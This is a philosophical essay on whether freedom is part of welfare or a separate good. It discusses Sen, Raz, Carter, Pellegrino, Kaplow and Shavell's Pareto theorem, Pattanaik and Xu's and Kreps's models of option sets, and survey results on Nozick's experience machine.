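Amartya Sen compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both may eat equally little, but the person who fasts could eat and the starving person can't. Sen calls the things people manage to do or be their functionings, and the combinations of functionings open to them their capability. Supporters of the capability approach, which Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed, judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, not only by what they end up with. If the difference between fasting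 and starving affects how well a person's life goes, then welfare depends partly on options that the person doesn't take.

The example supports only the claim that a person must have the option of eating in order to fast. A second restaurant wouldn't make it any more of a fast. Raz's view has a similar limit, because it requires an adequate range of options but not any particular option. Ruth still has plenty of options after her brother's deletion, so on Raz's view her autonomy is intact, at least with respect to her range of options.

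Vera loses autonomy when the planner conceals the letter, but if autonomy is only one part of welfare, gains in other parts can make up for the loss. The gain here is large, because concealing the letter spares her several miserable years in the city. Someone who objects to the planner only because autonomy is part of Vera's welfare may have to conclude that the planner did her good overall.

This view is most helpful with Tomas, because it explains how a contented man can be missing something. Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, has a purer example. Florence is a horse on a nature reserve, where a doting ranger plans every minute of her day to satisfy her desires. She never chooses anything. Wilcox holds that liberty is just having opportunities to determine the course of one's life, and that it is good for a horse or a human even when it adds nothing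 to their contentment. Wilcox also points out that, left to herself, Florence would form more particular desires, such as to swim in one lake or to keep company with one horse and avoid another. The ranger can't satisfy desires that she never forms. People who value freedom only as a means can accept this second point, since they can say that richer desires would have brought Florence more satisfaction. The first point depends on the reader's judgment that she lacks something even if richer desires wouldn't have made her more satisfied. That judgment has some weight, but readers can easily reach it by mistakenly picturing Florence as bored.

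### Can freedom benefit someone who does not care about it?

Tomas doesn't want more freedom, and Vera might not either. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage that person at all. Many philosophers use this as a test for theories of welfare. If the test is sound, autonomy may not be part of Tomas's good.

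That depends on what engagement requires. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, describes Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family is manipulative and whose religion shames her. It would be absurd to insist that these things are good for her. The usual explanation is that they aren't good for her because she doesn't value them. Fanciullo thinks valuing is too strong a requirement. Babies and cats can't value anything in the required sense, yet some things are good for them. And if someone spent a lifetime enjoying food, dancing and books without ever valuing enjoyment, it would be odd to say that the enjoyment did this person no good. Fanciullo proposes requiring only that a person have some positive feeling in connection with a thing, not that they value the thing itself.

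Autonomy can often pass that weaker test. Tomas may not care about the word "freedom" and still like deciding which field to plough, and get annoyed when his sister-in-law gives him orders. If so, autonomy isn't alien to him, and more of it could be good for him. Autonomy would fail the test for someone who took no pleasure in any kind of choice, but such people are probably much rarer than people who never think about autonomy.

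Adaptation makes indifference hard to interpret. Dale Dorsey gives the example of Stan, a successful lawyer who believes he would be better off in a small town near his family, but is too burnt out to feel anything at the prospect. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) suggests that Stan still has a disposition to enjoy small-town life, which his burnout masks. If Stan were full of energy and still turned glum on every visit, Mogensen would conclude that small-town life wasn't good for him. Tomas may be indifferent because years without a way out have masked his disposition to enjoy running his own life, or because they have destroyed it. We can't find out which by asking him while he still has no way out.

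On a hybrid theory of welfare, good things benefit only the people who endorse them. This gives freedom a second role, because people are less likely to endorse what others force on them, as Serena Olsaretti has argued. Intropi's *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* (2025) extends Olsaretti's argument from force to the removal of options. For example, a flight attendant who would exercise anyway might now do so because the airline will ground her if she gains weight. She may come to resent exercise that would otherwise have been good for her. Intropi concludes that even the freedom to damage one's own well-being is usually valuable. The argument has exceptions, since most people would still be glad to be well fed even if they had no choice about it.

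A more serious difficulty is that endorsement depends on the options people think they have. Suppose that a woman enjoys a family Christmas in a room she wrongly believes she could leave. The door is locked, but this doesn't reduce her endorsement. Intropi replies that people usually know whether they are free, and that a liberal theory of justice should assume that nobody deceives them about it. The first reply is fair but limited. The second relies on an objection to deception that the hybrid theory of welfare doesn't supply. Ruth and Vera don't know what they have lost, so their endorsement hasn't decreased.

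Intropi has another argument that doesn't depend on what people believe about their options. If people who could spend all day in bed go running instead, an observer has some reason to think that they endorse exercise. If they had no alternative, their running wouldn't provide that evidence. Similarly, anyone who knows about the register can no longer infer from Ruth's staying in carpentry that she prefers it to the law.

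Tomas endorses his life, so a hybrid theorist has to count the good things in it in full. If he doesn't endorse autonomy, he is no worse off without it. A theorist who dislikes this result could discount endorsement that comes from having had no alternatives, but would then have to explain why the cause of an attitude matters. Or the theorist could drop the rule that every benefit needs endorsement. Sobel and Wall defend a hybrid account in which objective and subjective elements both have a broad role and neither is subordinate to the other.

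### Freedom as a separate good

Ian Carter holds that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that it is worth something apart from the value of the particular things one is free to do. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview, Carter (2021) starts from the fact that people talk about freedom as a quantity, as when they say that a country has become freer or that everyone should have as much freedom as possible. If freedom mattered only because of what people could do with it, one could list the valuable options and stop talking about the amount. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka thought we should do this. Carter agrees that their conclusion follows if one measures freedom by how valuable the options are, and he takes that as a reason to define the measure without ethical terms. But the argument from ordinary talk isn't very strong, because "more freedom" may just be short for more of the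 freedoms that people care about.

Freedom can have non-specific value, that is, be valuable as such, even if it is only a means to welfare. Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) gives an argument for this value that any welfarist could accept. People can't foresee what they will want, so each does best to have as much freedom as possible, whatever it is freedom to do.

Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, presents and then rejects an argument for a stronger claim, that freedom adds value of its own to a life. Vasilij and Rose are equally happy Communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, agrees with the Party about everything and never feels coerced. Rose lives in New York, where she could do many other things, and gives her free time to propaganda for the cause. Suppose that being a Communist is the only valuable option either of them has. Many people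 would still say that Rose has the better life. Since the two lives differ only in how much freedom they contain, the argument goes, her greater freedom must be what makes her life better.

Anyone who counts autonomy as part of welfare can accept all of this and say that Rose is better off. To show that freedom is a separate good, one would need a case in which it makes things better without making her better off. Some philosophers think a world is better if its agents have more room to act, whether or not they benefit, but it is hard to find an argument for this that would persuade anyone who didn't already believe it.

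Pellegrino objects that the argument proves too much, and compares three lives to show why. Ludwig's parents sat him at a piano before he could understand what it was, and he has had a rich life in music without ever choosing it. Franz, a peasants' son, chose the violin late and became an acclaimed player. Wolfgang drifted freely from one bizarre scheme to the next and achieved nothing. Pellegrino argues that if freedom has value whatever one does with it, Wolfgang's life ranks level with Franz's and above Ludwig's. Worse, it would also follow that for any set of options with something valuable in it, there is a larger set of worthless options that is better overall. Pellegrino calls this the liberal repugnant conclusion.

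Carter says that the amount of freedom and the value of particular options both matter, so Ludwig's music can easily outweigh Wolfgang's freedom, and the ranking of the three lives doesn't follow. The repugnant conclusion does follow if every option adds the same value for freedom. Suppose that a valuable option is worth 10 and that each option, valuable or not, adds 1 for freedom. One valuable option then comes to 11, and twelve worthless ones come to 12. But if freedom can never add more than 5 in total, no number of worthless options will reach 11. A ceiling like that needs a justification. Some political philosophers think that choice is worth expanding only up to roughly the level that well-off citizens of rich liberal countries enjoy, though *Do we have too much choice* argues that further increases are possible and desirable.

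Pellegrino proposes that freedom adds no value itself but enables other things to have theirs. On this view, Ludwig's playing would have made his life better still if he had chosen it. Sen's example fits the proposal well, because the food in the cupboard does nothing for the person who is fasting except make their not eating a fast. The proposal differs from Carter's view when there is nothing worthwhile to enable. If a guard unlocks a prisoner's cell on a barren rock, the prisoner gains a little on Carter's view and nothing on Pellegrino's.

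On Carter's view, Ruth has lost something. Thomas Hurka suggested in 1987 that such a loss might matter because turning down an option makes a difference to what happens, and nobody can turn down an option they don't have. While Ruth could return to the law, it was up to her that she didn't. Tomas also has less freedom than he might have, however he feels about it. But if Vera's planner hides the letter from the city and arranges for her to have three new timber suppliers to choose from, she may end up with more freedom than before, though she would still have a complaint about the letter.

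### Freedom as a claim to respect

In *Freedom's Values*, Intropi distinguishes promoting freedom, which means trying to bring about more of it, from respecting it, which means not interfering with other people. Suppose you could stop a kidnapper from locking up two people by locking up one innocent person yourself. You should do it if only the total amount of freedom matters, but not if each person has a claim against you that you not interfere with them.

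Mogensen takes up Warren Quinn's related distinction between a morality of humanity, concerned with others' welfare, and a morality of respect. Respect involves recognising that rational agents have the authority to direct their own lives, even imprudently. This authority doesn't come from knowing best. A neighbour who understands politics much better than you do still has no right to cast your vote. So Vera can object to the planner without disputing anything the planner knows. Mill similarly writes that a person "is the final judge" in his own concerns, though he supports this with the claim about superior knowledge.

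Mogensen argues that respect for a person's choices is not just a form of concern for their welfare, as a welfarist may suspect. Mogensen imagines a being called Artemis, who reflects, forms sound judgments about what she has reason to do, and acts on them, but has no feelings. Mogensen claims that nothing can be good or bad for a being without feelings, and that Artemis's autonomy would still deserve respect. If both claims are right, respect can't be a form of concern for welfare, because Artemis has no welfare. Some philosophers will reject the first claim, because on some objective-list theories of welfare Artemis's achievements would be good for her. Others will lose the sense that they owe her anything once they fully picture her as indifferent to everything that happens to her.

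Ruth's complaint is against her brother. If a fire at the office had destroyed the register, she would have lost the same option but had nobody to complain about. Matthew Kramer argues that taking away an option so that a person can't misuse it shows distrust in that person's judgment. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because people can interfere without it. Intropi imagines an artist, Mildred, who fences off some quicksand purely as an installation, without thinking about Noah, who can no longer walk into it. Intropi holds that Mildred still had some reason not to interfere, though perhaps a weak one that her art could outweigh. Ruth's brother had the same kind of reason not to interfere, and no justification nearly as good as Mildred's.

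That difference makes Tomas a difficult case. If a landlord kept the villagers from leaving, the landlord wronged him, and Tomas's contentment doesn't count as consent, because the confinement produced it. But if the village was just poor and remote, nobody interfered with him, and others have respected him by leaving him alone. Anyone who thinks there is a reason to build him a road has to appeal to his welfare or to the value of freedom itself.

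The claim to respect also needs limits. Kramer allows interference with people who are not of sound mind, and in extreme cases with people who endanger themselves because they are badly mistaken about their situation. A planner could try to apply that second exception to Vera, who is badly mistaken about the city, but the planner could correct her mistake by telling her the truth. Mill allowed others to press unwanted advice on a person, so long as the decision remains his. Suppose the planner tells Vera everything, and she understands and still wants to go. Respect then requires the planner to give her the letter, but concern for her welfare requires the planner to burn it, unless making this choice herself adds enough to her welfare to make up for those miserable years.

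## What the theorems show: freedom, welfare and the Pareto principle

The planner who burns Vera's letter claims to know better than Vera what is good for her. But in 1970 Amartya Sen proved that freedom and welfare can conflict even when people judge their own good by their own preferences. A rule that gives each person a little freedom can clash with a preference they all share. Other economists have since proved results about giving freedom any weight beside welfare, measuring freedom, and the value of keeping options open. These theorems show which assumptions can't hold together, or what follows from them, but not which assumption to give up.

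Most of the results involve the Pareto principle: if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, the first is better. Economists usually take "better off" to mean getting more of what one prefers, and they call the number that represents this a person's utility. Philosophers who don't equate welfare with satisfied preferences will read the principle differently, which makes some of the theorems either less or more important to them.

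### Two readers and one book

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) gives the example of two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted by it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude reading it even more, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody did.

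| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude's ranking | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd's ranking | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Sen wanted a rule for ranking outcomes that meets three conditions. It has to work whatever preferences people happen to have. It has to obey the Pareto principle. And at least two people must each have some private matter, such as what they read, on which their own preference settles the ranking. Sen called this last condition minimal liberalism, because a society that gave only two people one such matter each would hardly count as liberal. Applied to the book, the conditions give the following:

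1. "Nobody reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude reads, so his preference settles the matter. It is better that nobody reads than that Prude does.
2. "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd reads. It is better that Lewd reads than that nobody does.
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". By the Pareto principle, it is better that Prude reads than that Lewd does.
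4. So Prude's reading is better than Lewd's, which is better than nobody's, which is better than Prude's. Whichever outcome one picks, another is better.

The same thing can happen with any two people and any two private matters. Suppose one person has the say between outcomes a and b, and another has the say between c and d. From best to worst, the first person ranks the four outcomes d, a, b, c, and the second ranks them b, c, d, a. Neither ranking is odd on its own. But a beats b by the first person's choice, b beats c because both prefer it, c beats d by the second person's choice, and d beats a because both prefer it.

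One way to avoid the paradox is to restrict the preferences. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, the cycle would disappear, and the best outcome would be for Lewd to have the book. But someone writing a rule for a whole population can't decide what those people will care about, and many people do care what others read. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* extends the paradox to Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom and argues that restricting preferences isn't an easy solution there either.

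Another way to avoid Sen's result is to reject his condition of liberty. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, lists several writers, including Robert Nozick, who had argued that the theorem depends on a misleading picture of liberty. Prude's right not to read a book is a right to put it down, which isn't obviously a right to have his preference settle how society ranks two states of the world. In a reply published under the original title, Sen (1971) observed that critics were disputing his definition of liberalism, not the validity of the proof.

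The critics seem to be right about rights, but their correction removes only the cycle. Suppose each man has his own copy of the book. Prude would rather not read it, whether or not Lewd does, and Lewd would rather read it, whether or not Prude does. If each does as he likes, Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, yet both would have preferred that Prude read and Lewd not. Freedom can therefore produce an outcome that everyone likes less than another, even without a social ranking of the outcomes.

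The two men could agree that Prude will read the book if Lewd leaves it alone. Both then get what they prefer, and neither loses a right. This is a good solution where people can make and keep such deals, but it would be hard to check that Prude was really reading and not pretending to.

Sen himself blamed the Pareto principle, and said in his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979) that considerations of liberty may require rejecting it. Unanimity does seem to carry less weight than usual in the book case, because both men's preferences in step 3 are largely about what the other reads. Those preferences may also differ from the men's welfare. Lewd's reading may disgust Prude, and a hedonist has to count the disgust, but on many theories of welfare it is doubtful that Prude's life goes worse because of what Lewd reads. If it doesn't, step 3 fails and there is no cycle.

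But people who take this line face a simpler conflict. Vera will be better off if the planner burns the letter. Suppose the planner and the neighbours, who like having her around, will be too. A Pareto principle about welfare then favours burning it, which conflicts with Vera's liberty even if no one else's liberty is at stake. If the principle is about preferences instead, Vera can block unanimity by wanting to go.

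### Welfarism as a limit on information

In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) points out that conditions on social judgments, including principles of this kind, also make certain information inadmissible, since the judgments must stay the same however that information changes. In *Equality of What?*, he defines welfarism in this spirit, as the view that we can judge how good a state of affairs is by knowing only how good the utilities in it are. A utilitarian, who adds up the utilities, and someone who considers only the worst-off person's utility are both welfarists, because neither uses any information except utilities.

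Suppose that in two states of affairs Ruth's utility is 7 and her brother's is 6. In one, he is cheerful because he has won a raffle. In the other, he has lost the raffle, but he has deleted her name from the register of lawyers and likes knowing that she can't go back to practising law. A welfarist has to call the two states equally good, because welfarism judges states only by people's utilities, and these are the same in both.

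John Rawls objected that utilitarians must count the pleasure people take in others' lesser liberty, a pleasure to which he thought nobody has any claim. Sen notes that one can reject welfarism without going that far. It's enough to think the brother's pleasure in the deletion is worth slightly less than an equal pleasure in winning a raffle.

Sen's "utility" means pleasure or the fulfilment of desire, which is narrower than welfare. On his definition, judging how well a person is doing partly by whether she is hungry, cold or oppressed already departs from welfarism, but an objective list theorist would count these things as part of her welfare. Sen also describes claims that don't depend on well-being at all. A woman may demand the same pay as the men beside her because she does the same work, not because she is worse off than they are. So counting freedom as part of a person's welfare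 departs from welfarism only in Sen's narrow sense, while valuing it apart from anyone's welfare also departs from welfarism in the broader sense philosophers use.

### Kaplow and Shavell: any weight at all conflicts with Pareto

Sen's paradox needs at least two people with nosy preferences, but Kaplow and Shavell (2001) prove a more general result in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. Suppose a method of assessment scores each complete description of the world, with higher scores for better worlds. Suppose also that everyone wants more of some good, such as money, and that the score is continuous in that good, which means that a small enough change in how much people have changes the score by as little as one likes. If the score depends on anything besides people's utilities, the method will sometimes rank one outcome above another that everyone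 prefers.

The proof is short:

1. If F isn't welfarist, there are two outcomes, x and y, in which everyone has the same utility, but F scores x higher.
2. Start from y and give everyone a little money. Call the result y+.
3. Because F is continuous in money, a small enough gift raises the score of y by less than the gap between x and y. So F still scores x above y+.
4. But everyone is better off in y+ than in y, and therefore better off than in x.
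5. So F ranks x above y+, although everyone prefers y+.

Ruth's case illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that she and her brother are the whole society, and that each has a utility of 10 whether or not her name is on the register, because she will never go back to the law or learn about the deletion, and her brother gets nothing from it. A developer who thinks that her freedom counts separately adds 2 points if she can return. The score is then 10 + 10 + 2 = 22 with her name on the register and 20 without it. If her name is deleted and each of them receives money worth half a point, the score is 10.5 + 10.5 = 21, which is less than 22, though both of them are better off. The same happens with a smaller weight on freedom if the gift is also smaller. If the developer had added only 0.02 points, money worth 0.005 points to each of them would make both better off and still leave the score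 lower.

Kaplow and Shavell conclude that nobody who endorses the Pareto principle can accept a non-welfarist approach, including one that judges policies by people's capabilities. But people who value freedom for its own sake already believe that it is sometimes worth a small loss of welfare, or they wouldn't give it any weight. The proof adds that this loss can fall on everyone at once.

Whether this is a problem depends on what "better off" means. If Ruth knows all about the deletion and would still rather have the money, then a rule that keeps her name on the register for the sake of her freedom overrides her own preference about her freedom, which is hard to defend. If she would be furious to find out, then she doesn't prefer y+ in the economists' sense, and the example fails. The problem is greatest for someone who thinks freedom counts even when people would knowingly give it up. If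 welfare is pleasure, the case is like Vera's. Everyone would feel better in y+, but a defender of freedom can plausibly say that y+ is worse.

A thick account of welfare avoids the theorem in a different way. If being able to return to the law is part of Ruth's good, the deletion makes her worse off, so x and y don't leave everyone equally well off. The developer can then prefer x on grounds of welfare alone. This won't protect every freedom, since an account such as Raz's requires only an adequate range of options, which Ruth may have even if she can't return to the law.

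### The replies to Kaplow and Shavell

The legal scholar Howard Chang answered Kaplow and Shavell while their result was still a working paper. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, Chang (2000) argues that their theorem needs two assumptions that logic doesn't require. One is continuity. Without it, someone could rank outcomes by total welfare and use freedom or fairness only to break ties. Ruth's name would then stay on the register as long as removing it didn't increase total welfare. This rule never violates the Pareto principle, and it isn't welfarist, because it can rank one outcome above another even when both have the same utilities. But it would give up anyone's freedom, including Ruth's, for any gain in total welfare, however small.

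Making freedom an absolute constraint doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion, although it seems to break with continuity just as sharply. If no gain could justify deleting the name, F would still rank x above y+ however large the gift, so it would violate the Pareto principle in more cases.

The other assumption is independence, which means that the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on what else is possible. Chang's main proposal violates it. Under this proposal, which works with any theory of fairness, people are entitled to the available outcome that the theory ranks highest, unless everyone would rather have something else. In effect, people have rights that they can all agree to waive.

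Under a liberal theory, Lewd should have the book and Prude should be left alone. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so Prude waives his right not to read it in order to keep Lewd from reading it. If Lewd couldn't read the book under any circumstances, he would have nothing to offer in return, and Prude would insist on his right. Whether "Prude reads" ranks above "nobody reads" therefore depends on whether Lewd could read it.

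Chang reports that Kaplow and Shavell call such violations of independence absurd. They imagine a society in which Bill, the richest person, can veto a change that would save everyone else from starvation. Chang replies that the absurdity comes from a theory of fairness that would entitle Bill to the status quo. Kaplow and Shavell also object that the tiniest administrative saving could outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that such a saving could do so only where everyone agrees to give up the fairer outcome.

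Chang seems to have the stronger argument, since whether people will waive a right normally, and reasonably, depends on what they can get for it. The proposal is hard to apply, however, because it requires knowing what is feasible and what everyone would agree to. Kaplow and Shavell point out that getting this information may be expensive. Chang accepts this and would count the expense when deciding whether to seek it.

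In a comment on the theorem, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) granted that it holds for a single society with fixed utility functions. But social choice theorists use "welfarism" in a stronger sense, which also requires the same formula for every set of utility functions people might have had. Suppose that one society adds up utilities and another gives priority to the worst-off, for a reason other than welfare, perhaps their different histories. Each society decides by utilities alone, so neither need violate the Pareto principle, but the overall method isn't welfarist in the stronger sense. Ruling out such methods requires further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence.

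Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed in their reply but said it made no difference to their purpose, because the principles they were attacking apply within a single society. Someone who thinks the punishment should fit the crime cares whether it does so in their own society, even if another regime would leave each person exactly as well off. Kaplow and Shavell are right, and the same is true of freedom. A person who objects to the deletion of Ruth's name is comparing two states of the same society, so Fleurbaey and colleagues' distinction doesn't protect the objection from the theorem.

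### Counting options

To give freedom a weight, one also has to say how much of it there is. In economics a set of options open to a person is an opportunity set, or a menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, and started from three axioms that sound harmless:

- **No choice.** Any two menus with only one option offer the same freedom, namely none.
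- **More is more.** A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- **Independence.** If one menu offers at least as much freedom as another, this remains so after one adds the same new option to both, and it works in reverse when one takes the option away again.

Under these axioms, the only way to rank menus is to count their options. For example, if the options are jobs, the no-choice axiom implies that {carpenter} is as free as {cook}. Adding lawyer to both keeps them equal, so {carpenter, lawyer} is as free as {cook, lawyer}. Likewise, {lawyer} is as free as {gardener}, and adding cook to both shows that {lawyer, cook} is as free as {gardener, cook}. So {carpenter, lawyer} is as free as {gardener, cook}, though they have no job in common. Repeating such swaps shows that menus of equal size are always equally free. And since two options give more freedom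 than one, adding the same further options to both sides shows that three give more than two, four give more than three, and so on.

Pattanaik and Xu called the resulting rule naive. Sen objected that it counts good and terrible options alike, so that by this rule someone with three terrible options is as free as someone with three excellent ones. He thought that we can't judge how free a person is without considering what she would have reason to want. He was objecting to the no-choice axiom. A person whose only option is the life she wants may be freer, in an important sense, than a person whose only option is prison.

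Someone who agrees with Carter that freedom has non-specific value can reply that neither person has any choice, and that they differ in how good their one option is, which is a different matter. This seems a fair defence of the no-choice axiom as an axiom about quantity, but it is a poor defence of counting options, because the independence axiom has a separate problem that doesn't depend on how good the options are. Suppose one person can work only in the city and another only at 10 Harbour Street, on the coast. Neither has any choice, so the no-choice axiom ranks them equally. If both can now also work at 12 Harbour Street, the independence axiom implies that they still rank equally. But the first person can choose between the city and the coast, which is surely more of a choice than one between two adjacent workshops.

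One can fix this by valuing variety. *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher 2015) builds on a measure by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe that lists the attributes an option can have, such as being a fast or a cheap way to travel, and gives each attribute a value. A menu's value is the total value of the attributes that at least one of its options has. A second workshop in Harbour Street then adds little or nothing. But someone has to decide which attributes matter and how much, which counting had seemed to avoid.

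Sher also points out that an option may be only partly available. If I own a bicycle, it gives me a menu of places to go. If the village owns it and somebody else has it a third of the time, I have a two-thirds chance of getting to each of those places. People who expect to need the bicycle may keep it in their rooms, so it may be unavailable even when nobody is riding it. How free I am therefore depends on how others behave as well as on the rules, and counting options doesn't capture this. The objective for human power described at the start also rests on axioms, but they concern a person's ability to attain her goals rather than the number of her options.

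### Keeping options open

In 1979, David Kreps asked what sort of person would prefer a larger menu today, knowing that she will choose from it later, rather than how much freedom a menu contains. Such a person might book a hotel with both a pool and a library because she doesn't know what mood she will be in.

Kreps assumed that the person can rank all menus consistently, and that her ranking meets two conditions. Adding options never makes a menu worse. And if adding certain options to a menu makes no difference, then adding them still makes no difference once the menu has grown in other ways. He proved that anyone who ranks menus like this ranks them as if she were unsure of her future tastes and expected to choose whatever she then liked best. In symbols, the value of a menu A is

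V(A) = p₁ × (the best she can do from A if she has taste 1) + p₂ × (the best she can do from A if she has taste 2) + …

where each p is the probability of a taste.

We can always construct such tastes. Adding to a menu every option that would make no difference to it gives a full menu, which any further option would improve. For each full menu, we can invent a future taste that only options outside it satisfy, so a person with that taste would get nothing from the full menu or from any smaller menu inside it. We then give each taste a weight, with much larger weights for the tastes invented for the worst full menus. Kreps's second condition guarantees that a menu and its full version satisfy exactly the same tastes. With suitable weights, adding up the weights of the tastes each menu satisfies ranks all menus as the person herself does.

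Suppose that Ruth will be able to make furniture or build boats next year. There is a 0.6 chance that she will be in the mood for furniture and a 0.4 chance that it will be boats. She will also be able to practise law if her name is on the register.

| | Worth to her in a furniture mood | Worth to her in a boat mood |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 10 | 5 |
| Boats | 4 | 9 |
| Law | 1 | 2 |

If she can only make furniture, the value of her menu is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If she can also build boats, she picks furniture in one mood and boats in the other, and the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. Adding the law to her menu doesn't change its value, because she wouldn't choose it in either mood.

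| Ruth's menu | Pattanaik and Xu's count | Kreps's value |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 1 | 8.0 |
| Furniture, boats | 2 | 9.6 |
| Furniture, boats, law | 3 | 9.6 |

So when her brother deletes her name, the count falls from 3 to 2, but the Kreps value stays at 9.6. The 1.6 points that boats add are instrumental, since they come entirely from the chance that she will want to build boats. Sher notes that Kenneth Arrow proposed modeling freedom in this way.

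Kreps's theorem leaves open whether freedom has only instrumental value. He proved that a ranking of menus can be represented as if it came from uncertainty about tastes, but the tastes in that representation may not be ones the person actually expects to have. Even Pattanaik and Xu's rule, which ranks menus by counting their options, can be represented in this way. If someone thinks that each option is equally likely to become the only thing she wants, every extra option adds the same amount for her, and she ranks menus exactly as their rule does. A person who values options for their own sake could produce the same ranking. Nehring and Puppe's measure of variety is likewise mathematically equivalent to a preference for flexibility. To find out whether a person's interest in options is instrumental, one has to know her actual expectations about her tastes as well as her ranking.

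Sher uses this equivalence to combine the two kinds of value. His example is Ann, who would never criticise the government because she believes in being loyal to it whatever it does. The freedom to criticise it has no instrumental value for her, yet it seems wrong for the government to take that freedom away. Sher gives each menu an instrumental value and a separate value for the access it provides, and proves that under certain conditions the overall value must be a weighted average of the two. If Kreps's value gets a weight of 0.9 and access a weight of 0.1, and access to each line of work is worth 2, Ruth's menu is worth 9.24 with law and 9.04 without it. A judge who uses this average behaves as if there were some chance that Ruth would want to return to law, though the judge knows there is none. Sher finds that valuing menus this way can conflict with the Pareto principle, as one would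 expect from Kaplow and Shavell's theorem.

Kreps's first condition isn't always realistic. A person who expects to be tempted may prefer a smaller menu, and so may parents who don't want to have to justify their decision about a prenatal test.

### The price of naming freedom, and of leaving it out

In the example with Ruth and her brother, a weight of 2 on her freedom means the system will reject changes that would raise their combined welfare by up to 2 points if those changes would remove Ruth's way back to the law. With no weight on freedom, it will delete her name to gain a hundredth of a point. Developers can choose the weight, but if freedom counts separately from welfare and does more than break ties, the system will sometimes choose an outcome in which everyone has less welfare than they would under an available alternative. Developers can make such cases easier to accept by letting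 people waive their freedoms. Somebody would then have to ask Ruth whether she preferred the money, and she could take it if she did.

Asking people first also matters in the case of Prude and Lewd. A system that only satisfies preferences could work out that both men would like Prude to have the book, and deliver it to him without consulting either. If the specification includes a right to decide what one reads that can't be waived, the system can't help the two men carry out a deal they both want. A right that they can waive avoids both results, but it leaves them with an outcome they both like less whenever they fail to agree.

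A specification that names freedom and measures it by counting options has its own problem, because options are easy to add. On a simple count, Vera's new timber suppliers more than make up for the hidden letter. A measure of variety is harder to raise with trivial options, but the developer then has to decide which differences between options matter.

Leaving freedom out matters least while the system is unsure what people will want. In Ruth's example, being able to build boats adds 4 × (1 − p) to the value of her menu, where p is the probability that she will be in the mood for furniture. At p = 0.6 this is 1.6, so a system that aims only at her welfare has a good reason to keep the boatyard open. At p = 0.99 it is 0.04, and almost any saving would justify closing it. The system may not need to predict her mood in advance, because if it can find out on the day, it can assign her the right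 work each time and achieve the full 9.6 without giving her a choice.

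## What people value: experiments and surveys on happiness, reality and control

Judgments about cases like Vera's usually come from philosophers. Experimenters have put related choices to larger groups, asking whether people would give up contact with reality for a more pleasant life, and whether they would pay to make a decision themselves.

### Nozick's machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick described the best-known of these choices, which is whether to plug into a machine that can give you any experiences you like. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. The machine works perfectly, you won't remember plugging in, and other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick expected most people to refuse. If they do, and for the right reasons, they care about something besides how their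 lives feel. That doesn't show that they care about freedom, but people who cared only about how their lives feel couldn't want freedom for its own sake.

Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some cited responsibilities to other people. In the 1974 version, the user comes out every two years to choose new experiences, and 9 percent of the refusers said something to the effect that coming out would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could give.

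Professional philosophers answer in much the same way. In a large international survey in late 2020, 77 percent of those who answered the question said they wouldn't enter the machine, and 13 percent said they would. On theories of welfare, 53 percent accepted or leaned towards an objective list, 19 percent desire satisfaction, and 13 percent hedonism or a similar view. Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited completed the survey. The survey also had no question about what belongs on the list, so it doesn't show that most philosophers count freedom as part of welfare. Philosophers also aren't clearly better judges of the machine than other people. In an experiment by Guido Löhr, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent than other people's.

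### Attachment to the life one already has

Everyone who considers Nozick's offer believes that they live outside the machine. Refusing it therefore preserves their home, friends and plans as well as their contact with reality, and a wish to keep either their current life or that contact could explain the refusal. Psychologists call an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are *status quo bias*. To measure its effect, researchers can ask people to imagine that they are already in the machine.

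In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning from a reliable source that their lives so far had been simulated, and being offered the chance to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 percent chose reality when told nothing about the life outside. The share was 13 percent when they would wake up in a maximum security prison, and 50 percent when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

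Students who cared only about pleasure should have left the machine for Monaco, and those who cared only about reality should have left even for the prison. De Brigard concluded that many people just want to keep the life they have. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still attributes the reluctance to plug in partly to status quo bias, and adds risk aversion as another cause.

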